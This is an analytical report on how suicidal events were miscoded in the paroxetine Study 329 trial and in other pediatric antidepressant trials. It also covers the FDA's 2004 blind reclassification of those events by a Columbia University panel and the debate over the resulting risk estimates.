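| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms read | 31 | 40 | 22 |
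| Events on the forms | 159 | 257 | 77 |
| Events in the company's listings | 136 | 240 | 67 |
| Missing from the listings | 23 (14%) | 17 (7%) | 10 (13%) |

The company lost about the same share of events on paroxetine as on placebo, so the losses probably didn't bias the overall comparison much. But 12 of the 23 missing events on paroxetine were psychiatric, compared with 4 of the 10 on placebo.

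### How headaches hid the psychiatric events

The 2001 article had no row for psychiatric events as a whole. It lumped them with headache and dizziness in a class called "nervous system", but the published numbers are detailed enough to separate them.

| Events in the "nervous system" class | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 115 | 65 | 1.7 |
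| Headache and dizziness | 54 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 61 | 15 | 3.8 |

The groups differ in size, so the comparison uses events per patient. The paroxetine group had 115 events among 93 patients (1.24 per patient) and the placebo group had 65 among 87 (0.75 per patient), a ratio of about 1.7. Without headache and dizziness, the rates were 0.66 (61/93) and 0.17 (15/87), a ratio of 3.8.

The ratio for a whole class is the average of the ratios for its parts, weighted by the number of placebo events in each part:

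(50 × 1.01 + 15 × 3.80) / 65 ≈ 1.65

Headache and dizziness made up 50 of the 65 placebo events, or 77%. They were equally common on paroxetine and on placebo, so including them pulls the paroxetine-to-placebo ratio toward 1. Excluding them also raises the imipramine-to-placebo ratio from 1.9 to 3.2.

The company's study report had diluted the difference less because it kept headaches in a separate class called "body as a whole". Its nervous system class had 106 events on paroxetine and 42 on placebo, so the rate on paroxetine was about 2.4 times the rate on placebo. Someone therefore moved the headaches to a different class between the report and the article. Le Noury and colleagues used MedDRA's separate psychiatric class and counted 103 events on paroxetine, 63 on imipramine and 24 on placebo. By that count, the rate on paroxetine was four times the rate on placebo.

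These are all counts of events, and one teenager can have several, so a ratio of 3.8 doesn't mean that 3.8 times as many patients were affected. Analysts can also get a large ratio from almost any table by choosing which rows to remove after seeing the results. That objection isn't very strong here, because MedDRA separated psychiatric from neurological disorders long before anyone reanalyzed the trial.

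The article also had a 5% cut-off, so splitting could have hidden harms too. It reported 265 adverse events on paroxetine, compared with 338 in the study report and 481 in the reanalysis. The overall adverse event rate on paroxetine was 1.2 times the placebo rate in the article and 1.4 times in the reanalysis. Lumping therefore did far more than the cut-off to hide the psychiatric harms.

### Why patients left the trial

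Investigators also classified withdrawals, choosing each patient's main reason for dropping out from a short list. One option was "adverse experiences including intercurrent illness"; an intercurrent illness is any illness that happens to occur during a trial. In its tabulation, the company left 20 withdrawals during the main phase under intercurrent illness, six of them on paroxetine. It listed one overdose on paroxetine but did not give "suicidality" as the reason for any withdrawal.

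The reanalysts used the case report forms and narratives to replace the vague entries with specific ones. They attributed five withdrawals on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo to suicidality, and still listed the overdose separately. The total number of withdrawals for adverse events rose only from 11 to 14 on paroxetine and from 30 to 31 on imipramine, and stayed at 6 on placebo. The company had counted nearly all of these patients as withdrawing because of adverse events, but its table did not show how they had been harmed.

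Another 65 patients finished the eight weeks but left without entering the continuation phase. The company attributed 44 of these departures to lack of efficacy, including 23 in the placebo group. The reanalysts accepted only 30, including 17 in the placebo group. Six of the placebo patients recorded as leaving for lack of efficacy had depression scores low enough to count as responders, in some cases only 2 or 3 points. The reanalysts also changed the reason for leaving to suicidality for two patients on paroxetine. The company's labels had made placebo look less effective than it was and paroxetine look a little safer.

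Classifying why patients left the trial took more judgment than coding the verbatim terms. Only patients who had serious adverse events, or whom the company recorded as leaving because of an adverse event, had a written narrative. For the others, the reanalysts had to reconstruct the reason from the forms. They coded the forms blind, but a full case file can reveal the treatment, and in several cases the original investigators had already broken the blind.

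### How much weight the reanalysis can bear

Study 329 is a single trial with about 90 patients in each group, so its estimate of the risk is rough. GSK's *Statistical Appendix for response to question 3 of EMEA Article 31 referral*, prepared for the European drug regulator in 2003, gives a better estimate by comparing paroxetine with placebo across the company's pediatric trials. The odds of a possibly suicide-related event were 2.14 times as high on paroxetine (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 5.28). For events this rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. The pooled trials included Study 329, so the analysis isn't an independent check, but it suggests that paroxetine does raise the risk, though probably by less than fivefold. For hostility, the odds ratio was 7.13 (2.46 to 20.69), which chance can hardly explain.

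GSK's adult trials showed no such difference. Possibly suicide-related events occurred in 66 of 8,481 patients on paroxetine (0.8%) and 55 of 5,808 on placebo (0.9%). Among adults under 30 the figures were 1.8% and 1.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adult results were therefore a poor guide to the risk in teenagers, which made the coding of adolescent events more important.

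The reanalysts read only 93 of the 275 case report forms. GSK had posted about 77,000 pages, but the reanalysts could view them only one page at a time through a remote connection and couldn't print them. Reading the 93 forms took about a thousand hours, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from them. The reanalysts chose the 85 patients whom the company listed as withdrawn and 8 others known to have become suicidal. This was a sensible way to find grave events quickly, but the share of events missing from the company's listings may be different for the other 182 patients. A suicidal event recorded on an unread form but never copied into the listings would still be missing from all three counts.

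Some of the recoding was a matter of opinion. Le Noury and colleagues name three patients whose classification as suicidal or self-injurious others might dispute, and say that treating the taper differently would also change the figures. Their second reader was a clinician without MedDRA training, and although the two readers agreed, the team did not calculate a measure of agreement. They also put all dizziness in the cardiovascular class, because they thought high doses of imipramine probably caused most of it by affecting the circulation. Partly as a result, the cardiovascular count on imipramine rose from 60 in the study report to 130. On paroxetine it rose from 7 to 44, but the reasoning is weaker for that drug, since dizziness while coming off it could well be neurological. The new classification may therefore overstate paroxetine's cardiovascular harm.

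Two of the seven reanalysts had a financial interest in the outcome. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine. A law firm had paid Jon Jureidini, a professor at the University of Adelaide, for expert analysis of GSK documents in a class action over Study 329. Some members of the team were also discussing a book about the case. The team acknowledges that readers might suspect any such group of bias, because some members came together over doubts about the published conclusions.

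These interests are a good reason to check the team's work, and others can do so because the team published spreadsheets showing the verbatim terms, the company's terms and the team's codes side by side. The most important finding depends least on the team's judgment. The investigators who saw the patients wrote the verbatim terms, and the company's own study report already counted seven suicidal patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. Rejecting every disputed case in the reanalysis would not change those numbers, or the fact that the preferred term didn't describe what happened to those patients. The reanalysis's exact figure of 11 deserves much less confidence.

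### Replies, and the state of the article in 2026

In 2013, before the reanalysis appeared, GSK wrote that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading. The year before, GSK had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including the unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents. One allegation was that the company had helped to prepare and publish the 2001 article and that the article was misleading.

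In 2015, nine of the 22 original authors, including Keller, rejected the reanalysis and wrote that it was "pejorative and wrong" to call their trial misreported by either 1990s or current standards. *Study 329*, a letter by Jureidini, Healy and colleagues published in the *BMJ* the following February, lists the three faults that Keller's group alleged: bias and a lack of blind ratings of harms, too little detail about methods, and a failure to consider what researchers knew about depression in children when they designed the trial. On the first point, the reanalysis describes blind coding of the verbatim terms. The third objection partly answers criticisms of the trial's design, but it doesn't explain why a suicide attempt should be coded as emotional lability.

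Keller's group also objected that the reanalysts had relabelled emotional lability as suicidality. The reanalysts answered that the clinicians who interviewed the teenagers had described suicidal thoughts and behavior, and that the company's coders had then introduced the term "emotional lability". GSK's narratives from the other trials show the same sequence, so the reanalysts are right on this point.

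The journal was slow to act. Its editor, Andrés Martin, completed an inquiry in July 2010 and decided that no further action was necessary, and the findings never became public. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* predicted that the reanalysis would hardly affect prescribing, because the FDA had warned about paroxetine in young people more than a decade earlier. Other researchers continued to cite the Study 329 article, though, some of them favorably. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) counts 451 citations.

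On 8 September 2025, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. On 30 September, the journal attached an expression of concern to the article, which warns readers of doubts while an inquiry continues. The notice was the first against the article in 24 years, and it doesn't specify the concerns. Peter Doshi, the *BMJ* editor who founded RIAT, called it "devoid of detail".

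Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026 for lack of standing. Murgatroyd had sued under a consumer protection law, and the judge found that he hadn't plausibly shown that a journal article is a consumer good or service. The ruling didn't address whether the article is accurate, and Murgatroyd can file again with a different argument. In early April 2026 the journal's review was still open and the article hadn't been retracted.

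## How the FDA had suicidal events relabelled blind in 2004

An FDA reviewer checking GSK's pediatric trials of paroxetine noticed the "emotional lability" coding, and the agency asked GSK to separate out the events that looked suicidal. GSK's new report reached the FDA on 22 May 2003 and showed more suicidal events on paroxetine than on placebo, most clearly in Study 329.

Over the previous few years FDA reviewers had also gone through the pediatric trials of eight other antidepressants and found nothing to suggest a risk of suicidality, the agency's word for suicidal thoughts and behavior. But each company had coded its events in its own way, so the reviewers could have missed the same problem in those trials. Thomas Laughren, who led the FDA's team for psychiatric drugs, described the agency's attempt to find out in a memo to its outside advisers, *Background Comments for February 2, 2004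 Meeting of Psychopharmacological Drugs Advisory Committee* (Laughren, 2004). The memo mostly explains why the agency gave up on the companies' labels.

### One letter, eight interpretations

On 22 July 2003 the FDA wrote to the makers of the eight other drugs, among them Prozac, Zoloft and Effexor. It asked them to count suicidal events much as GSK had done:

1. Search the preferred terms for the fragments "suic" and "overdos".
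2. Search the investigators' verbatim terms for 15 fragments, including "cut", "gas", "hang", "jump", "slash" and "self harm". Companies could throw out irrelevant matches, such as the "gas" in "gastrointestinal".
3. Read the narratives of all serious adverse events, without knowing the treatment, to catch cases that the search had missed.
4. Pick out the "suicide attempts", which the letter defined as including every patient who had shown self-injurious behavior.

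The replies arrived in August and September, and Laughren's team couldn't compare them. No company accounted for all the cases its search had found and its staff then dropped. Some sent narratives only for the patients they had judged suicidal. At least one had sorted some of its cases while knowing which patients were on the drug. Another had left out events that appeared to have begun before the patient entered the trial. Some companies called almost everything they found a suicide attempt, even when the records held too little information to tell.

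The letter had asked for a list of accidental overdoses but hadn't mentioned accidental injuries, and most companies dropped the injuries without reading them. When the FDA asked one company about its exclusions, the company sent a list that included a child who had stabbed himself in the neck with a pencil during a test. That may well have been an accident, but a search for the 15 fragments would not have flagged it, because they didn't include "stab" and none of them appeared in the company's description.

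Companies also wrongly labelled some events as suicidal. Psychiatric News' *Data Fail to Answer Key Question About SSRIs’ Suicide Risk* quotes two examples that Laughren gave at the advisers' meeting in February 2004. One child got angry and banged his head into a wall twice, which the company listed as "possibly suicide-related". The other, a girl, had only slapped herself in the face, which was counted as a suicide attempt.

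While it waited for the replies, the FDA had one of its own reviewers reread the companies' original submissions. For one drug, the reviewer found a strong sign of risk where the company's reply showed only a weak one. The reviewer knew which patients had taken the drug, so the difference doesn't prove that the company was wrong, but it shows how much a result could change when different people classified events from the same trials.

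Laughren partly blamed the FDA, because its instructions hadn't been detailed enough for eight companies to interpret them the same way.

### Why the agency went outside

Senior FDA officials agreed on 16 September 2003 that outside experts should reclassify the events blind. Laughren's team briefly considered doing it in-house but rejected the idea because the staff weren't experts in suicide and most of those who might have done the work had already seen many of the cases. The agency hired a group at Columbia University that had already developed a way of classifying such events.

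The Columbia ratings weren't finished until June 2004. Britain's drug regulator had already acted on the figures it had, and by 10 December 2003 it had advised against five antidepressants for depressed patients under 18. According to Psychiatric News, critics of the FDA thought the data were "straightforward" and saw no reason to wait.

The FDA had already recommended against paroxetine for depressed children in June 2003 and urged caution with the other drugs in October. Laughren argued for waiting because an error in either direction would hurt patients, since doctors might trust a dangerous drug or stop using a helpful one. The companies' own figures already pointed to a risk, as the critics said, but no one could estimate its size from counts that included a slap as a suicide attempt and left out a pencil in the neck. The advisers generally endorsed the plan in February (Laughren, 2004,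 *Overview for September 13 & 14, 2004 Meeting*), but they also told the agency to strengthen the drugs' labels without waiting for the results.

### Finding the cases again

On 24 November 2003 the FDA sent stricter instructions to all nine companies. Each company had to account for every patient it excluded, and could exclude a patient for only three reasons: the event came before the patient was assigned a treatment, it came more than 30 days after the last dose, or the search had matched an irrelevant word. The company had to supply a narrative, a short account of what happened, for every other patient the search found and for every patient with a serious adverse event.

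The Columbia group reported the outcome in its paper *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*, which covered 25 trials with 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. The text search had found 114 events that the companies considered possibly suicidal. Adding accidental injuries, overdoses and all serious adverse events brought the total to 427.

The 313 extra events could contain suicidal cases that everyone had missed. They also protected the raters from bias. FDA's *Background Information on the Suicidality Classification Project* points out that mixing in other events kept the raters from knowing how anyone had first classified a case. Experts who received only the original 114 would have known that a company had already judged each one to be suicidal.

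An event still got into the collection only if its label contained one of the text fragments, it had been coded as an accident, or it counted as serious. One 11-year-old boy held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself. His event was labeled "exacerbation of major depressive disorder", which matches none of the fragments. The reviewers found it only because he was hospitalized, which made the event serious. If he had gone home instead, it would probably not be in the data.

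Laughren knew about this gap. He wrote that the only safe method would be for experts to read every case report form for the more than 4,000 patients, which he considered infeasible. At the pace of the team that later reanalyzed Study 329, reading 4,562 forms would take some 49,000 hours. The FDA had easier access to the forms and could have gone faster, but the job would still have taken one person years.

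### What the raters were not allowed to see

The companies wrote the narratives from the case report forms and other sources, such as hospital records. When the information was available, they included the patient's age and sex, any earlier suicidal behavior, family history of suicide, current stresses and whether the patient was hospitalized.

The FDA then gave each narrative a random case number and removed the drug's name, the company's name, the patient's identification number, the diagnosis and the treatment group. It also removed the name and type of every other medicine the patient was taking, because an expert might have guessed the antidepressant from the medicines doctors often prescribe for its side effects.

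The Columbia staff also removed the company's preferred term, the investigator's own label and the note of whether the event was "serious". They could presumably see these labels while removing them, so it helped that none of the raters worked at Columbia.

### The categories and the rule for intent

C-CASA has eight categories, which fall into three groups.

| Category | What belongs in it | Group |
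|---|---|---|
| Completed suicide | None occurred in these trials | Definitely suicidal |
| Suicide attempt | A self-injurious act with at least some intent to die, whether or not it caused an injury | Definitely suicidal |
| Preparatory act | Steps toward suicide that the patient or someone else stopped, or a suicide note | Definitely suicidal |
| Suicidal thoughts | Thoughts of killing oneself, or a wish to be dead | Definitely suicidal |
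| Self-injury, intent unknown | Self-harm with no way to tell the reason | Unclear |
| Not enough information | Possible self-harm, but too little detail to decide | Unclear |
| Self-injury without suicidal intent | Deliberate self-harm for some other reason, such as relief from tension | Not suicidal |
| Other | Accidents, and psychiatric or medical events without deliberate self-harm | Not suicidal |

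The FDA planned to use only the definitely suicidal events in its main analysis. A second, worst-case analysis would add the unclear ones.

The transcript of the FDA's *Joint Meeting of the CDER Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004) includes real cases from several categories, read out by Kelly Posner when she presented the Columbia project at the advisers' second meeting. An 18-year-old who heard a voice ordering him to jump from a roof, went up and didn't jump was classified as having made a preparatory act. One 10-year-old had scratched her arm with scissors, with nothing else on record, and another had swallowed a little after-shave lotion while angry. Both were classified as "intent unknown". A girl who made shallow cuts on her wrist and said that cutting gave her a release was classified as having injured herself without suicidal intent.

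Most of the difficulty was in judging intent, because few narratives stated it. The raters could infer it from one "clinically impressive" act or circumstance, such as a gunshot to the head or a jump from a tall building, or from two weaker pieces of evidence. These could be the method, the number of pills, an earlier suicide attempt, earlier self-injury, suicide in the family, or the place of the injury on the body. Cuts on the legs, for example, usually point away from suicide. Posner told the advisers that the raters were to go by what was probable, not what was possible.

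### One narrative through the scheme

A girl in one of the trials set herself on fire. Her siblings put out the flames at once, and she had minor burns on her abdomen and left shoulder. She said she had been angry with her parents for leaving her alone at home, where she was afraid, and that she had acted on impulse and hadn't meant to kill herself.

The raters first decided that the patient had set herself on fire on purpose, which ruled out an accident. She denied wanting to die. If the raters had accepted that, they would have classified the event as self-injury without suicidal intent, and neither of the FDA's analyses would have counted it. But the rule let them infer intent when it was "missing, unclear, or denied", and they judged the act strong enough evidence to outweigh her denial. They rated it a suicide attempt, as the company had, so both analyses counted it.

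That rule is debatable. Patients sometimes deny suicidal intent afterwards because they are ashamed or want to go home, but a frightened and angry child may also do something terrible without wanting to die. Writing the rule down helps because the raters would then apply it in the same way to a girl on placebo.

The case also shows that the blinding was incomplete. The narrative that Posner read out begins with the statement that the girl "attempted suicide by immolation", so the conclusion was still in the text after the label had been removed. That hardly mattered for a girl who had set herself on fire, but it could have mattered for a 17-year-old who was described in her narrative as having "attempted suicide" with eight tablets after a fight with her father. Eight tablets of an unnamed drug don't reveal much about intent, and the raters had no way to know whether the phrase came from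 the girl or from someone's opinion of her.

### Nine raters and an audit

Nine specialists in suicide who had not worked on the trials rated the narratives. They trained by conference call, practiced on sample cases and discussed their mistakes. Three of them then rated each narrative independently and were not allowed to discuss particular events. Nine people can form 84 different trios, and each trio was assigned only about five cases, so no two like-minded raters could decide the outcome of many cases.

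If the three raters disagreed, they reviewed the narrative again. If they still disagreed, they discussed the case by phone, with a different member of the panel in charge. The majority didn't automatically win, and sometimes the lone dissenter persuaded the other two. They would have classified a case as "indeterminate" if they couldn't agree, but this never happened.

All three raters agreed from the start on 366 of the 427 events (86%). Two of the three agreed on 59 events, and all three chose different categories for the other two. The Columbia group also calculated an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between events rather than differences between raters. The median across categories was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. This is good agreement, although the many plain accidents and illnesses among the events probably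 made the 86% easier to reach.

The FDA then checked whether other people could get the same results. Solomon Iyasu, who ran the audit, recruited two pediatricians, a pharmacist and a psychiatrist from the agency, none of whom was a suicide specialist or had seen the cases. Posner trained them in a two-hour call. Iyasu's team drew 64 events from 423, deliberately taking more of the difficult ones, and three of the four auditors rated each event.

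The auditors' final ratings matched the experts' on 57 of the 64 events, or 89%. The kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84. In six of the seven mismatches, the auditors chose the more severe category. Using the auditors' ratings would have changed the FDA's main analysis for three of the seven events, adding two to the definitely suicidal group and removing one.

Posner had told the advisers that only experts could infer intent from such thin narratives. The audit suggests otherwise, since four people without that expertise nearly matched the panel after two hours of training. Much of the skill must have been in the written rules. But the audit couldn't show that the ratings were right, because the auditors had the same teacher and read the same narratives as the panel. Iyasu said that there was no gold standard to test the ratings against, and that he was measuring only whether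 the method was reproducible.

Columbia and the panel passed the ratings to the FDA without analyzing the results themselves. The FDA's analysis led to the boxed warning on antidepressants for young people in October 2004, as Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents* recounts.

### How far off the companies had been

To compare its labels with the companies' labels, the Columbia group counted only each patient's most severe event, which left 377 patients. The table below is calculated from the totals in *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*.

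| Experts' rating | Company: possibly suicidal | Company: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely suicidal | 82 | 15 | 97 |
| Unclear | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| Not suicidal | 12 | 237 | 249 |
| Total | 114 | 263 | 377 |

The experts added 26 patients to the possibly suicidal group, which includes the definite and the unclear cases, and removed 12. Thirteen of those added had suicidal thoughts, one had made an attempt, one had carried out a preparatory act and 11 were unclear cases. Nine of those removed had injured themselves without suicidal intent, two had other psychiatric problems and one had had an accident.

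For suicide attempts the picture is quite different. The companies had counted 78, and the experts rejected 45 of them. They found only one attempt that the companies had missed, so their total was 34. (Elsewhere the same paper puts the companies' number at 87.)

Kappa shows how much worse the agreement on attempts was. The two sides agreed about 331 of the 377 patients: 33 had made an attempt and 298 hadn't. That is 88%, which sounds fine. But most patients had clearly not attempted suicide, and two people who handed out 78 and 34 "attempt" labels at random would agree on about 74% of patients anyway. Kappa is the part of the remaining gap that the real agreement covers:

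(0.878 − 0.740) / (1 − 0.740) = 0.53

For possibly suicidal events, observed agreement was 90% and agreement expected by chance was 56%, giving a kappa of 0.77. The companies were fairly good at identifying such events but much worse at classifying them.

The 45 rejected attempts amount to only about 1% of the patients in the trials, but they outnumber the real attempts. Because the harm is so rare, this many misclassified events is enough to distort the ratio between drug and placebo.

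The Columbia group blamed the 45 rejected attempts on the companies' tendency to call any self-injury an attempt, and wrote that the companies had received no definition, which Laughren's memo contradicts. The FDA's letter of July 2003 had told the companies to include every patient with self-injurious behavior, whereas C-CASA requires some intent to die. Many of the rejected attempts may therefore have come from companies doing what the FDA had asked. This doesn't explain all of them, because some companies had also called suicidal thoughts an attempt, and thoughts aren't self-injury under either definition.

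The 26 added cases understate how much the original coding had hidden. They come from comparing the experts' ratings with the lists that companies drew up after the FDA had told them to search the doctors' own words. By then GSK had pulled its suicidal events out of "emotional lability". So the 26 are the patients whom the companies still missed after the regulator had asked them to look. Nobody counted how many more the first safety tables had hidden.

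### Errors that came before the companies

Posner showed the advisers three labels and stressed that they had come from the doctors at the trial sites, not from the companies. A 10-year-old had tried to hang himself with a rope after an argument with his father, and the investigator called it a personality disorder. When a patient impulsively took 11 tablets and then went to school, the investigator labelled it a "medication error". The third label was for the girl who slapped herself.

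Even accurate coding would have put the first two labels into the safety table, where no one would have recognized the events as suicidal. It is less clear who was responsible for the slap's label. In 2004 Posner blamed the site, but the 2007 Columbia paper uses a slap labeled as a suicide attempt to illustrate the companies' labeling habits. Both can be true if the company accepted what the doctor had written.

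The raters could correct a bad label only when the narrative of the event was detailed enough, and often it wasn't. Laughren told the advisers that the narratives were "absolutely" lacking in detail and that the vast majority didn't mention intent. As in Study 329, the doctors had often asked only general questions, so the details were never recorded. This is why the Columbia group later developed a scale for asking patients about suicidal thoughts and behavior during a trial.

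The raters also depended on narratives that company staff had prepared after the FDA began asking about suicide. The staff chose which details to include from the forms and hospital records, and they may have known which patients had taken the drug, since the blinding came afterwards. There is no evidence that any company slanted its narratives, and the raters did find 26 cases in them that the companies had labeled as something else. But nobody compared the narratives with the original records. Iyasu told the advisers that his audit had not checked the narratives' quality or the clinical material behind them.

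## What the relabelled events showed and how the result was disputed

While the Columbia panel was still rating events, FDA epidemiologist Andrew Mosholder estimated the risk from the companies' own labels. The agency therefore had two analyses of nearly the same trials, one using the old labels and one using the new. In both, suicidal thoughts and behavior were nearly twice as common on antidepressants as on placebo. The relabelled events gave a slightly lower figure, but that difference is easy to overinterpret.

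### Mosholder's count on the companies' labels

*Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs* (Mosholder, 2004) pooled 22 placebo-controlled trials of nine drugs. The companies had found suicide-related events in 74 of 2,298 patients on a drug (3.2%) and 34 of 1,952 on placebo (1.7%). There were no suicides, which Mosholder considered only partly reassuring. Patients had taken the drugs for a combined 407 years, so the true rate could still be as high as one suicide per 136 years of treatment.

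He divided the rate of events on the drug by the rate on placebo within each trial, then combined the trials. The combined ratio was 1.86, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.25 to 2.78.

Mosholder distrusted the companies' "suicide attempt" category because it included every kind of deliberate self-injury. He relied instead on events that the companies had also marked as serious, mostly because the patient was hospitalized or in danger of dying. There were 54 such events on the drugs and 24 on placebo, a ratio of 1.89 (1.18 to 3.04). In the depression trials, this was about one extra serious event for every 12 years of treatment.

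### The FDA's count on the experts' labels

Tarek Hammad, a medical reviewer at the FDA, analyzed the Columbia ratings and presented the results to the agency's advisers on 13 September 2004. He published them in 2006 with Thomas Laughren and Judith Racoosin. According to the FDA transcript, he set aside 260 of the 427 events as irrelevant. The other 167 occurred in 141 patients, and he counted each patient once, under their worst event. He then dropped 21 patients whose events fell outside the double-blind period and 11 who had injured themselves without suicidal intent.

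That left 109 patients. Of these, 33 had attempted suicide or prepared to, 45 had suicidal thoughts, and 31 had events that the panel couldn't classify because it lacked information about intent. Hammad's main analysis used the 78 patients in the first two groups, and his worst-case analysis used all 109. Only 87 of the 109 came from the 115 cases that the companies had originally reported, and the other 22 came from the wider search and the new ratings.

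The main analysis of the companies' trials gave a risk ratio of 1.78 (1.14 to 2.77). Hammad then added the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), a publicly funded trial of Prozac that had just finished. Nine patients on Prozac and two on placebo had suicidal events in that trial. With TADS included, the main ratio rose to 1.95 (1.28 to 2.98) and the worst-case ratio was 2.19 (1.50 to 3.19). Hammad estimated that short-term treatment with SSRIs, the class that includes Prozac, Zoloft and Paxil, made two or three more in every hundred depressed patients suicidal.

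TADS was the only one of the 24 trials whose own confidence interval excluded 1, the value for no difference. Hammad calculated that a trial would need about 200 patients per group to detect a tripled risk if 5% of placebo patients had events, and about 800 if 1% did. Most of the trials had around 100 per group or fewer. He put more weight on the consistency of the results, since events were more common on the drug in most of the trials.

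### Whether bad labels had inflated the risk

Mosholder compared the two analyses in an August 2004 memo circulated with Seligman and Trontell (2004), *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum*. The table combines his comparison with the later figures that include TADS. Each entry gives the drug-to-placebo ratio and its confidence interval.

| Events counted | All trials | SSRI trials in depression |
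|---|---|---|
| Companies' serious events, Mosholder's method | 1.89 (1.18–3.04) | 1.87 (1.10–3.18) |
| All the companies' suicide-related events, Mosholder's method | 1.86 (1.25–2.78) | 1.58 (0.99–2.52) |
| The same events, Hammad's method | 1.81 (1.24–2.64) | 1.62 (1.03–2.54) |
| Experts' definitely suicidal events, Hammad's method | 1.78 (1.14–2.77) | 1.41 (0.84–2.37) |
| The same, with TADS | 1.95 (1.28–2.98) | 1.66 (1.02–2.68) |

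The Columbia group said its estimate was lower because misclassified events had inflated the earlier one. But removing false cases that are spread equally over both groups should raise a ratio. So either the companies mislabelled more events on the drug than on placebo, the two analyses counted different events, or the ratio fell by chance.

Across all trials, the experts' labels barely changed the ratio, which fell from 1.81 to 1.78 with the same statistical method. The drop was larger in the SSRI depression trials, from 1.87 to 1.41, and the result there lost statistical significance. But more than half of that drop appears when all the companies' events are counted instead of only the serious ones, before any relabelling.

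Forest, the maker of citalopram (Celexa), told the FDA that it had listed six patients in a European trial as suicide attempts only because their preferred term was "suicide attempt". Their event descriptions didn't document any self-injury. Mosholder's list of patients shows that three of the six were on citalopram and three on placebo. With these six, the trial had 16 attempts among 121 patients on citalopram and 9 among 112 on placebo, a risk ratio of 1.6. Without them, it had 13 and 6, and the ratio rises to 2.0, so the wrong labels had hidden part of the difference between the drug and placebo.

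The totals for all 22 trials fit the same pattern. The companies had overused the label "suicide attempt" more than any other, and it had the lowest ratio, about 1.6 (49 patients against 26). The ratio for serious events, which were less open to argument, was about 1.9.

The two analyses also covered different periods. Mosholder included events up to 30 days after treatment ended, and Hammad stopped after one day. In the trials of venlafaxine (Effexor), the shorter period excluded 3 of the 13 events on the drug and 2 of the 4 on placebo. One of the excluded placebo events was a 13-year-old girl who had got angry and kicked a cabinet. Dropping these five events raises the simple ratio of drug to placebo events from 3.3 to 5.0, almost exactly the 4.97 that Hammad reported. For paroxetine, the shorter period made the drug look safer because it excluded five serious events that happened two to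 four days after treatment ended, all in patients who had taken paroxetine.

Some changes in the estimates for individual drugs rest on very few patients. Mosholder traced the fall in sertraline's ratio, from 2.5 to 1.5, to one additional case on placebo.

Hammad's worst-case count is the closest match to the companies' category of possibly suicidal events, and it gave a higher ratio, 2.19 against 1.81. TADS explains part of the gap, though it raised the main estimate by only 0.17. So there is little sign that the companies' errors had inflated the overall risk. In the SSRI depression trials, the ratio did fall from 1.62 to 1.41, but a change of that size could easily be chance. The published totals don't show how much of the fall came from new labels, new cases or the shorter period.

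### Whether the FDA should have warned sooner

Mosholder had predicted this outcome in February, writing that relabelling might change the results for individual drugs but was unlikely to change the overall finding. Meanwhile, large numbers of children were taking the drugs. He therefore proposed that the FDA discourage doctors from giving depressed children any antidepressant except fluoxetine (Prozac), the only one approved for them.

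His superiors disagreed. Avigan (2004), in *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs*, supported the analysis but thought the data were too limited to justify an instruction to avoid all unapproved use. He wanted the FDA to inform doctors and families about the possible risks in the meantime. Trontell (2004), in *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum*, agreed that families should be told, but thought the data might contain systematic errors.

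Trontell also described how such an error could arise. SSRIs have recognizable side effects, such as an inner restlessness called akathisia, from which doctors or patients may have guessed who was on the drug. If that influenced who stayed in the trial, sicker patients might have remained on the drug while similar patients on placebo left. This is a reasonable worry, and a reply to Mosholder's remark that it was hard to conceive of a bias that would create a false signal. But it wasn't a reason to wait for Columbia's reclassification, because raters reading anonymous narratives can't undo a bias that entered at the clinic.

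His superiors were right to doubt that fluoxetine was safer, though. Mosholder had favored it partly because its ratio was 0.88, but Trontell pointed out that the confidence interval was wide enough to include a doubled risk. Data from TADS then raised the ratio to about 1.5. A recommendation presenting fluoxetine as the safer drug would have looked poor within months, although it still had better evidence of benefit than the others.

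The FDA's public statements in the meantime are harder to defend. In October 2003, it said in a public health advisory that it had not been able to rule out an increased risk, although Mosholder's preliminary review had found a statistically significant increase across the trials a month earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives examined the agency's handling of his work at a hearing in 2004. Relabelling gave the FDA a result that its advisers trusted more, but the agency could have disclosed the preliminary finding, with its weaknesses, while the experts worked. In August 2004, Seligman and Trontell themselves described the two sets of results as "very similar".

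### Why poor data might make the finding stronger

Several advisers worried that the trials were too small and too inconsistent to trust. Thomas Newman, a pediatrician and epidemiologist on the committee, argued that these faults made the finding more convincing. In a randomized, double-blind trial, missed events and wrong labels usually hide a difference, so a difference that shows up anyway is probably real. He calculated from Hammad's confidence intervals that chance would produce the most impressive result only about 5 times in 100,000.

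Newman had picked the worst-case analysis, which gave the smallest p-value. The same calculation for the main analysis gives about 0.002 with TADS and 0.01 without it. Both are still low, and Hammad had chosen the main outcome in advance, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

But Newman's argument works only for errors unrelated to the treatment. If the drug changes what patients tell their doctors, or what doctors write down, poor data can create a false difference as easily as hide a real one.

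### Whether patients on the drug simply reported more

Antidepressants can make people restless and sometimes more talkative, and patients with side effects may see their doctor more often. Patients on the drug might therefore have mentioned suicidal thoughts that patients on placebo kept to themselves.

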